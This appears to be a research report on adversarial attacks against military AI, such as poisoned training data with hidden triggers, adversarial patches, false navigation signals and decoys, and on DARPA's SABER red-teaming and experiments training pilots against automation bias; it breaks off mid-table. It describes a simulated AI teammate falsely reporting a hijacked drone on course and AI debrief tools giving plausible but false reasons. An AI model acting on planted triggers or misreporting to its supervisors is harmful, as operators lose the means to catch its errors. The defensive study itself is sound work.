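Corrupted training data can also go unnoticed. An enemy who slips altered examples into the data can produce software that works normally until a chosen object or signal, called a trigger, appears, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include that trigger. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, maps eight points at which an enemy could attack a military AI system. At one of them, the enemy changes the scene that the sensors record, so misleading examples enter the training data without a break-in. This could affect wingman aircraft if engineers retrain the aircraft's software on data from earlier sorties, because enemy pilots' actions would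 have influenced that data.

Jamming is usually easier to notice than a false navigation signal, which can make an aircraft report the wrong position while still indicating normal accuracy. If a wingman reports that it is ten miles from the fighter and the fighter's radar shows eight, the pilot should not trust the wingman's target coordinates until the pilot knows why the distances differ.

A wingman may detect an enemy's feint accurately, respond as it learned to in training, and open the gap that the enemy wanted. A second sensor would not reveal the problem, because the detection was correct. The pilot would have to notice that the response no longer serves the task. The tests below deal mainly with perception, so they provide almost no evidence of how easily an enemy could provoke such a response.

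### RAND's tests of hiding

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US defence systems than academic research implies. They imagined US forces using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications to find a valuable object that an enemy wanted to hide, with AI searching the data and people reviewing what it found.

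For the camera test, researchers filmed a Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They put printed patterns, called adversarial patches, on the Jeep and on the ground along its route. They designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detection models, which is the best case for an attacker. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. In the real footage, the patches could make the models detect one Jeep as two objects at 100 feet, but they stopped working above about that height because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

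One of the models often labelled the Jeep a building, a mistake an enemy could have benefited from without using a patch. The model had been trained on satellite images of towns and cities, but the test took place in high desert and dense foliage.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that attackers need knowledge that is hard to get, but their results only modestly support this. They trained a small image classifier that was 73% accurate. An attacker with a full copy of it could reduce its accuracy to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data could still reduce it to 18%. These simulated attackers could alter every pixel, which someone painting a vehicle cannot do. RAND's stronger argument is therefore that attacks are hard to make work outdoors.

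Another part of the argument is that simpler deceptions often work better. Software that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on clean recordings. A sophisticated adversarial attack lowered its accuracy to 70%, but reducing the sampling rate of the recordings lowered it to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sophisticated attack, because its inventors designed it for use against transcription software.

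In a simulated radar test, small metal reflectors on vehicles reduced the software's combined score for finding and identifying them from 57% to 32%. Retraining the software brought the score back to 56%. The reflectors would also create bright spots that might attract attention.

The study is less informative about attacks on false targets, the error that matters most when a pilot authorises a shot. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for later work because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. They also left out attacks that require breaking into a computer network.

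Their reassurance about video is probably too strong as well. They calculate that if a patch worked on 99% of frames, software would still spot the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A patch that works in one will probably work in the next, so the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

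### Physical tests in 2026

A pattern's effect depends on how many pixels it fills, which varies with its size and the camera as well as with height, so RAND's limit of about 100 feet is not a general safe height. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, filmed real cars from about 130 feet up a building and from a drone at about 200 feet. A printed sheet of roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 75% of normal.

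Woo and Lee had full knowledge of the detector, an older model called YOLOv3, and used only three cars. In the physical tests, they measured the detector's confidence, which does not directly show how often it would have missed a car. Some of the effect may also have come from simply covering the roof, since a random pattern in the same place reduced confidence by 29% in their digital tests.

Small adversarial decals quickly become less effective as the camera gets higher. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated attacks on software that marks out vehicles in an image. With the camera nearly overhead, the attacks succeeded in 69% of cases at 19 to 30 metres but only 4% at 50 to 63 metres. When each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide, and any detail finer than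 a pixel blurs away.

They then put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. None of the 21 attempts at equivalent heights within the simulated range succeeded. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is 13%, so the result does not rule out the 12% they had found in simulation. The 21 pairs of photographs came from only seven poses, and if each pose counts as one trial, the upper limit rises to about 35%.

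Camouflage over a whole vehicle may work better than a patch because it covers more of the image. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% against three groups of vision models in tests with a 1:18 scale model. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), every physical attack succeeded, but the tests used very few images and a 3D-printed car in front of projected photographs.

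These results support RAND's view that distance weakens printed patterns, but Woo and Lee's work with cars suggests that defenders should not treat the patterns as harmless. In air combat, patterned paint is an unlikely threat because an enemy fighter many miles away fills few pixels. Decoys, jamming and unfamiliar aircraft seem more plausible threats, and they have received much less public testing.

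### What SABER set out to discover

DARPA began its SABER programme in 2025 on the premise that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown", because testers have had little ability to assess deployed systems for these weaknesses (DARPA, *SABER*). An earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), had worked on defences for machine-learning models and tools for testing them. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations of attacks had taken place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the AI's inner workings.

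The two judgments conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues tested ways of hiding objects from models, most of which they had trained or chosen for the purpose. SABER is meant to cover a working system's surroundings, sensors, data and links as well as its model. Bastian, the programme's manager, complains in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work was "overly focused on the model". Printed patches could pose little risk on their own even if the risk from a decoy combined with jamming is still unknown.

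In SABER, a red team (a group authorised to imitate an enemy's attacks) is to attack an uncrewed ground vehicle and then a rotary-wing drone, in exercises lasting nine months each. The main measures are the vehicle's average speed and the share of missions the drone completes. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that the red team will receive different amounts of inside information. This could provide a test, on real equipment, of RAND's claim about attackers' knowledge.

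Bastian's briefing gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

effectiveness = 1 ÷ (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*T* + *w*₃*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the attack's time and cost on a common scale, and the three weights add up to one. Including cost fits RAND's argument about cheap deceptions, but it can make the total misleading. With equal weights, a team whose attack always halves performance would raise its score by about 55% if it cut both time and cost from 0.6 to 0.3. The attack would be easier to repeat but would do no more damage each time, so a commander would need to see the damage separately.

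Public news since the launch has mostly been about contracts. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February 2026, and the contract database HigherGov lists an award of up to $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin the same month. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. DARPA does not appear to have published any test results by early December. If the four months of preparation began in February and the programme kept to its schedule, the drone exercise would start around March 2027.

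Results from that exercise would apply only partly to an FQ-44. The test drone carries a camera and possibly a thermal sensor, and it flies much more slowly than a jet. The programme also covers electronic attacks only if they make the AI err, so it excludes jamming that only cuts a link, though a wingman's commander would still have to plan for such jamming.

### When several sensors help

Zhang and colleagues recommend sensor fusion, which combines data from different kinds of sensors, because an attack on one kind usually fails against another. For example, a printed pattern that works against a camera does not work against a radar. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss a target 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both miss it only 1% of the time. If half of each sensor's failures have a shared cause, such as a hill in the way, both miss it about 5% of the time.

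The rule for combining the sensors also affects how easily an enemy can deceive the software. If the software reports a target when either sensor detects one, an enemy must fool both to hide but only one to plant a decoy. If both sensors must agree, planting a decoy becomes harder and hiding becomes easier. A wingman could reasonably use the first rule to warn the pilot of threats and the second to recommend shots.

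Several sensors can also fail together. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian crossing a road with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with a laser. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

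Zhang and colleagues, drawing on the official accident report, point out that two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have been wrong. They recommend that software keep tracking an object when its label changes. Uber later made a similar change, and investigators reported that it would have prevented the collision.

A wingman's display should show the pilot when a contact's label has changed repeatedly. If the label has switched between "fighter" and "airliner" three times in ten seconds, showing only the latest one hides a strong reason to check before approving a shot. Sensor fusion does little to counter a false navigation signal if all the sensors' target coordinates depend on the aircraft's own estimated position.

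### Why a passed test does not cover the next attack

A red team can prove that a weakness exists, estimate what it would take to exploit, and record how the failure looks from the cockpit. If it finds no weakness, even after many trials, the result covers only the attacks it tried, and an enemy can choose a different one.

A poorly designed attack can also make a system look safer than it is. Shrestha and colleagues found that their attack on one image model succeeded in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary decal of the same size. The model seemed immune because their method for designing the pattern was flawed. After they corrected it, the attack succeeded in 5.9% of cases.

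Simulation can also lead testers to choose the wrong attack. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, patterned strips around a car reduced the detector's confidence more than a pattern on the roof did, but outdoors the roof pattern worked better. A red team that had tested only the strips outdoors would have underestimated the danger.

Specialists do not yet agree on a good test for corrupted training data. *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes government-led red teams for leading AI companies, expresses uncertainty about how to test for data that an enemy corrupted before a model's main training. If the corrupted data causes a fault only when a specific trigger appears, a red team that does not know the trigger could run thousands of normal missions without seeing the fault.

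Once defenders know of an attack, they can often retrain the software against it, as RAND did in its radar simulation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that defenders can distribute a finished software update within hours, while training people takes weeks. Pilots could therefore fly for weeks with a wingman whose behaviour has changed since they last trained. Discovering the attack may take even longer, because an enemy who hides successfully leaves little to notice.

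SABER's published measures cover the machine's performance but not whether a supervisor noticed the attack. Commanders would learn more from a red-team test of a wingman if a pilot supervised the aircraft during it. Testers could record how long the pilot took to suspect a problem and whether any independent check was available in time. They should also include flights without an attack so they can count false alarms.

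## Experiments on training people for automation that fails

Noticing an attack is a skill that pilots may need to practice. Instructors can warn them that the software sometimes fails. They can also use failure-exposure training, in which trainees experience realistic failures of the automation. Most experiments that compare the two methods used students and a simulated industrial process, so they are better evidence of how people learn to check automation than of how well fighter pilots would check it.

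### Wrong diagnoses and missed faults

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments with a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Software keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits. When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and proposes a repair. People can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. They also have two smaller tasks, and every check takes attention from them.

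Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested 24 people with a diagnostic aid. The aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) reports that the people who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the system more often when no alarm was showing. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is about five people, too few to show whether the training prevented any errors.

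Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite failure. They recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, for two four-hour sessions on different days. On the first day, the students learned to find and repair faults by hand. On the second, they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had caught. For the other half, it worked perfectly. Both groups heard beforehand that the aid could fail and that they should check it.

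The test followed on the same day, lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Result in the test | Only warned | Warned and met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
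| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Experience greatly reduced omission errors at the first fault the automation missed. The groups were small (the percentages appear to be eight out of ten and two out of 11), but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. By the second missed fault, the students who had only been warned had caught up, because they had learned the same lesson from the first. The training therefore helped mainly with the first failure, which for a commander could be a wingman running out of fuel without raising an alert.

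The training did not reduce commission errors. About three-quarters of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis, whichever training they had received. Those who rejected it had checked 89% of the relevant information on the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who accepted it.

In a later experiment, researchers trained 45 people for 3.5 hours on a process-control simulation. In training, the automation either worked perfectly, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. A week later, everyone spent three hours with automation that sometimes missed faults and sometimes misdiagnosed them. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the diagnosis was wrong. Wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults did.

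### Why the benefit may not spread

People who trained only with missed faults may have learned that the aid sometimes failed to raise an alarm but was always right when it named a fault. This was true in training, so they had good reason to watch the system more closely between alarms but no reason to doubt a diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues regard this kind of trust, which has the specificity Lee and See described, as desirable because a person who finds one function unreliable should not automatically reject the others. But training on one failure may therefore leave people unprepared for another. A pilot who has practised with wingmen that fail to report low fuel may watch the fuel display closely and still authorise a shot at an airliner mislabelled "hostile".

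Bahner and colleagues cite contrary evidence from an older study by Muir and Moray, in which distrust did spread from one function to another. The Berlin experiments were also small, and finding no difference among 23 people does not prove that there is none. Even so, three experiments had consistent results, and an air force would be taking an unnecessary risk if it assumed that its training would carry over to other failures.

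### One early failure

A larger Berlin experiment, reported by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey in *Misuse of automation*, compared the effect of a single bad experience with that of many good ones. After two practice sessions, 88 engineering students worked with the life-support aid. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students accepted that final diagnosis.

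| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier failure | Failure at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (about half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (about two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Overall, an early failure reduced commission errors by about three-quarters, but nearly all of the difference came from the shorter sessions. After two hours, the students who had experienced a failure did hardly better than the others. With so few errors, that could be chance, or the benefit could have begun to fade.

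Ratings of trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly over the next ten correct diagnoses, but never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. Over the two hours, the students who had seen a failure checked 97% of the necessary information, compared with 92% for those who had not, and they did not take significantly longer to decide. Manzey and colleagues, who report the same experiment in their 2012 paper, conclude that failures affect people more strongly than good experience does.

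Checking more readings does not always reveal an error. In another experiment in the 2012 paper, 18 students accepted a wrong diagnosis, although 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error had spent much longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it had spent no longer than they did when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

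The researchers stopped the simulation at the final error and asked the 88 students what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped part of the check. The other five had completed it, but four of them seemed not to have taken in what they saw. A squadron that recorded only whether a pilot opened the radar page would count a check as successful even if the pilot had not taken in the information. To detect this, instructors could pause a simulator mission and ask the pilot what the radar showed.

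### Instructions, prompts and a second crew member

An effective warning could replace failure-exposure training and save simulator time. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on research for NASA, describes an experiment that compared several simple remedies. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, as if steering an aircraft, and responded to events on gauges and a map. An automated monitor announced most of the events and gave instructions. It missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the monitor could err and that the gauges and map were always right.

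The wording of the training affected how many of the six wrong instructions students followed. Students told that they could check the monitor followed an average of 3.84, and those told that they must check it followed 3.31. A third group, who also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids and that this leads to omission and commission errors, followed 2.59.

That is about a third fewer commission errors than in the first group, after a few minutes of explanation. But the best group still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the explanation had no effect on omission errors. The Berlin experiments gave both groups a general warning and then added experience, so they do not show how failure-exposure training compares with this more specific warning. The two could also work well together.

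Neither displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction nor adding a second crew member helped. The second person had to solve arithmetic problems as well as monitor, much as the back-seater in an F-15E has other duties. Skitka adds that a companion study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, though it had no solo pilots for comparison. These results fit the Patriot record, in which several operators made the same mistake.

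People with a low opinion of the automation don't necessarily check it carefully either. In an earlier experiment in the report, students thought the monitor's instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when they were actually correct 94% of the time. The students still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. A pilot who tells an instructor that a wingman's software is unreliable may still follow its recommendations.

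Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots "remembered" warning signs that had not been there, so a debrief that relied on memory could teach the wrong lesson, and replaying the displays would be safer.

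### Trained doctors and planted AI errors

Recent experiments with doctors come closer to testing people on modern AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

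The doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

A 20-hour course therefore did not make the doctors immune to AI errors. It may still have helped, since untrained doctors might have done worse, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. The result suggests that an air force can't rely on hours of AI instruction as evidence that its pilots can catch errors.

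A second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a change to the display. Seventy-two doctors with AI training received six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the AI's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other AI models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

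The "Verify" prompt in the NASA study appeared with every instruction, right or wrong, so it didn't show people which ones to doubt. A coloured rating can direct attention to the cases that need it. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Beyond Predictions*, where 272 people predicted strangers' incomes, most of them with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Information about the AI's performance improved their results, and seeing its confidence in each prediction or its accuracy on similar cases helped them judge when to follow it.

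Such cues can also mislead. Behzad and colleagues deliberately chose the cases in that experiment so that the displayed figure was reassuringly high for half of the AI's wrong answers. An enemy's decoy could likewise cause a wingman's display to show a high figure when the AI is wrong.

### A drone crew with a deceptive teammate

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment closest to commanding a wingman, which used a simulated reconnaissance drone. Each of the 30 teams had two participants and a "synthetic" pilot. One participant planned the route and the other photographed ground targets. They sent text messages to the pilot, which they believed was a computer program but was really a researcher in another room following a script.

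Ten teams received ordinary training. Ten received calibration training, which lowered their expectations by telling them that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes. During their practice, the pilot was slow to answer a message, and a researcher prompted them to resend it. The last ten received coordination training, in which the pilot shared information early and asked for anything missing after 20 seconds instead of 60.

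Each team then flew five 40-minute missions. In some, the pilot misunderstood messages. In the last mission, a simulated hijacker took the drone towards an enemy position while the pilot falsely reported that it was on course. To overcome the attack, a participant had to notice the contradiction and report it to intelligence staff through a separate channel.

Teams given calibration training kept a steadier level of trust. After the fifth mission, they agreed more strongly than the other teams that they trusted the pilot, although their scores on a longer questionnaire did not differ significantly. They were no better than the ordinary group at overcoming the pilot's failures. Coordination training did improve teams' chances of overcoming these failures, although its designers had expected it to help with equipment failures instead. Because this result was unexpected, it is promising but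 needs repeating.

The result is another reason not to judge training by ratings of trust. It also suggests that good communication habits may help people deal with failures they have not practised. A crew used to receiving a position report every 20 seconds may notice sooner when the reports stop making sense. But Johnson and colleagues analysed the hijacking together with the misunderstood messages, so the result does not show whether either kind of training helped against deception specifically.

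Few other training experiments include a deliberate deception, and none of those described here tested fighter pilots. The French aircrew who practised judging a drone's targets improved, but they were not learning to catch the rare errors of a dependable system.

### Reliance drills

Training can wear off, and software updates can introduce new failures, so squadrons need a way to check whether pilots still catch errors. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose planting mistakes in an AI system's output and recording whether users notice. They compare these reliance drills to the fake scam emails companies send their own staff. A user who accepts a planted mistake would get a warning the first time and a course if it happens again.

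In their military example, software analyses satellite data and intelligence reports for operators who watch for hostile activity. The drill includes planted errors of varying severity, which operators have to find by comparing the analysis with other data. Hunter and colleagues insist that such drills be run only in training, because a planted error during a real operation could kill someone. They suggest long sessions to reproduce the effort of staying alert when little is happening.

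The drills are still a proposal. Hunter and colleagues had outlined a trial but not run it. It would divide about 150 medical students into three groups, given no AI help, ordinary AI help, or AI help with one or two planted errors followed by feedback. The researchers acknowledge that drills could make people anxious or lead them to reject good advice.

A few drills would reveal little about one pilot. Someone who misses 20% of planted errors would still pass five drills in a row about a third of the time. A 95% chance of seeing that pilot miss at least one error would require 14 drills. Squadrons could combine many pilots' results to learn more quickly whether a particular display or software version tends to mislead people. They would also need to count how often pilots rejected correct recommendations.

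### Whether exposure causes distrust

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people work with an AI that drew diagrams and made errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of them. People who saw more errors used the AI less, which may be sensible, since an AI that fails half the time should be used less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, even though failing at something easy might seem more alarming.

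Distrust becomes a problem when people abandon automation that outperforms them. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* summarises experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people began with a favourable view of an automated aid but relied on it too little after using it, even when it performed better than they did. This underuse disappeared when they received continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own. Pilots could receive the same comparison after each simulator mission, including cases where the wingman was right and they were wrong.

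The frequency of failures in training matters too. In the Berlin experiment on missed faults, the aid failed on two of ten faults in practice and three of 14 in the test, so practice gave the students a good idea of how often it would fail. A wingman might fail once in 1,000 tasks. Instructors would have to show failures far more often than that for most pilots to see one, and pilots could then leave the simulator believing that the aircraft is much less reliable than it is. Telling them the real rate might help, but these experiments did not test that.

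### How long the effects last and how far they carry

Most of these experiments tested people on the day they trained or soon after. The longest delay was a week, in the study of 45 people. During that test, differences in trust between the training groups disappeared once everyone had seen the automation fail. A pilot might go months between simulator sessions without seeing a wingman fail. None of these experiments covers a gap that long, so an air force would have to retest its own pilots to find out how often they need a refresher.

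The life-support simulation resembles a commander's job in that people supervise software that is usually right, have other work to do and must decide whether a check is worth the effort. But the simulation's readings were always accurate, and two to four of them were enough to check most diagnoses. A fighter's sensors may be jammed or out of range, so a pilot who has learned to check the software may have no independent evidence to check it against.

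Pilots in combat also have less time than the Berlin students, who could open several graphs. A pilot might only have time to glance at one display. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026) suggests that a pilot under fire may find a recommendation, a brief reason, a confidence level and the next action more useful than an exhaustive explanation.

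Expertise does not reliably keep people from missing automation errors, although fighter pilots might catch more of them than engineering students because they have far more training. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The experiments on failure exposure are compatible with that conclusion, since the exposure reduced some errors without eliminating them.

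The largest difference is that pilots face an enemy. A valve leak is not deliberately timed, but an enemy can wait until a pilot is busy and then send a false signal. An enemy who knew that pilots practised mainly with jamming would also have good reason to use decoys instead.

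## Training programmes for commanders and a syllabus drawn from the evidence

Pilots who practise against several kinds of deception give an enemy fewer weaknesses to exploit. No air force appears to have published a course of this kind for commanders of wingman aircraft, but parts of one exist. An American unit is writing the first tactics, and there are simulators, a debriefing tool, and exercises on AI more generally.

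### The Experimental Operations Unit

The US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit (EOU), based at Nellis in Nevada, works out how to use CCAs before ordinary squadrons receive them. The unit dates from 2024 and its job is to develop a "playbook" of tactics and procedures, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. Its members work beside the manufacturers' test teams, so they learn about the aircraft while engineers can still change it.

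In April 2026, the U.S. Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit operated a YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base for several days. No engineer or test pilot controlled any of the flights, according to the service's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Operators used a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start the take-off and send the aircraft new orders during flight. Because they weren't also flying a fighter, the exercise was better practice for launching and tasking a wingman than for commanding one from a cockpit.

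A second exercise, at Creech in July, focused mainly on basic tactics. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* reports that the CCAs flew with crewed aircraft and that the service's operational testers observed. Neither release reports how well the operators performed or what mistakes they made.

The unit's commander, Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, described its methods at a February 2026 panel, transcribed in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). The unit treats mission autonomy much like a student pilot. The software must show it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft before the unit gives it harder tasks.

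Plans for training the humans are less developed. When asked whether the unit needed a training syllabus for the cockpit tablet, Jensen replied that the tablet should be as easy to use as a smartphone. That is a good goal for the controls, but a pilot who has mastered them may still not know when the label "hostile" is wrong. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, said "We're not there yet" when Penney, the panel's chair, asked how pilots would adapt as the software changed.

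Both officers said trust comes from repeatedly seeing the aircraft do what pilots expect. Repetition teaches normal behaviour, but most of the Berlin students who had practised only while the aid worked perfectly overlooked the first fault it missed. The playbook therefore needs to include failures as well as successes.

### Linking simulators and real flights

The US Navy's Joint Simulation Environment puts pilots in realistic cockpits surrounded by domed screens. In a demonstration there, F-35 pilots used tablets to control several simulated CCAs at once. NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics in Joint Simulation Environment* says pilots can fly more sorties there in a week than on open-air ranges in a year, but it gives no figures on workload or errors. Extra sorties will help pilots catch failures only if some include failures.

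*Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall recommended both simulations and exercises as the next step in building trust. *Blending Live Enemies With Virtual Ones Is Transforming The Way Fighter Pilots Train* (Hunter, 2022) describes how fighter pilots already combine the two by flying real aircraft against a mix of live and virtual enemies.

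This method could suit training on AI vulnerabilities. A pilot could fly a real F-22 alongside a real FQ-44 while a false contact appears only on the pilot's display. The pilot would face the deception under real acceleration, without anyone having to make the real wingman misbehave. Instructors would need an unmistakable signal for ending the simulation, because a pilot who expects planted errors might dismiss a real warning.

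### ARCADE and the debrief

After a flight, a pilot can question a human wingman about why they turned away until the cause is clear. At early demonstrations of mission autonomy, software engineers searched through code to find the cause, which Jensen thought would never work in a pilots' debrief.

ARCADE, the Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine, is meant to solve this problem. It takes in the mission plan and flight data, and pilots question it as they would a human wingman. MIT Lincoln Laboratory delivered a prototype to the EOU in early July, apparently in 2026. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the project, says pilots could find the same answers in the raw data, but the tool would save time because a debrief can involve dozens of questions.

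The idea grew out of research by Gu, Siu and colleagues (2025) in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*. They built a tool for people who construct a house with an AI partner in the video game Minecraft. The tool replays both partners' views side by side, and a language model answers questions about what the AI did. The model works from a description of the mission and a log of events, not from the video.

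Gu and colleagues note that military debriefs usually sort errors into perception, decision and execution. A wingman that mistakes an airliner for a bomber has made a perception error. If it identifies the bomber correctly but chooses a poor intercept, it has made a decision error, and if the autopilot fails to fly the chosen turn, that is an execution error. Pilots can use these categories to decide which of the wingman's functions to watch next time.

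One of the Minecraft partners follows a decision tree, and the log records which branch was active, so a user can check the language model's answer against the rule that produced the action. A wingman with learned tactics may have no such rule, and the language model could then give a plausible but false reason. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a language model's explanations of a robot's behaviour were clear but not consistently accurate. ARCADE's developers acknowledge the risk of invented answers and say they have made progress against it, but they have not published an accuracy rate. Until they do, pilots should be able to see the flight data behind every answer.

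Gu and colleagues also outlined an experiment but had not yet run it. People would work with the AI three times, with or without the debriefing tool between sessions. The researchers could plant faults in the AI's perception, decisions or actions and see whether people worked out the cause.

### AI lessons at West Point and in Britain

Kahn and colleagues' experiment at West Point left open whether the academy's teaching helps cadets reject wrong AI advice. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that the Army must produce its own evidence. Hay wants researchers to study soldiers using AI at the Army's combat training centres, where they could vary fatigue, stress and pace and measure how these affect soldiers' reliance on AI. A unit short of sleep might accept far more bad advice than a rested one. Most published experiments used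 people who were presumably rested, so such studies would fill a gap.

Britain's Army Cyber Association organises an annual competition in which teams try to stop simulated cyber attacks, according to the British Army's *Defence Cyber Marvel*. The 2026 event was to bring together more than 2,500 people from 29 countries in 36 teams, according to the government's *UK to lead multinational cyber defence exercise from Singapore*. The British Army's *Global cyber competition secures and strengthens key relationships*, apparently about the same competition in another year, lists building and training AI to help commanders make decisions among the key tasks.

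The account of how the exercise shows officers that AI can be fooled comes from Advai, a company whose staff were examiners at the 2024 event (Carruthers, 2024, *Advai enlisted to teach Army Adversarial AI*). *Advai's Day Out Teaching the Military how to Exploit AI Vulnerabilities* (Carruthers, 2024) describes a general watching live video in which software draws a box around the general's face. Someone runs a little code, and the box disappears. This is probably a memorable way to show that AI can miss things, but it gives the general no practice at noticing a missing box without being told.

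West Point is the only one of these programmes where a published study has measured how people respond to wrong AI advice. The EOU, the Joint Simulation Environment, ARCADE and Defence Cyber Marvel appear to have published no learning results.

### A seven-step syllabus

The syllabus in this table is an inference from the evidence, not an official programme, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | What the pilot does | Main reason |
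|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal behaviour and limits | Reads a short guide, flies set exercises, then experiments freely | A pilot has to know what is normal to notice what is not |
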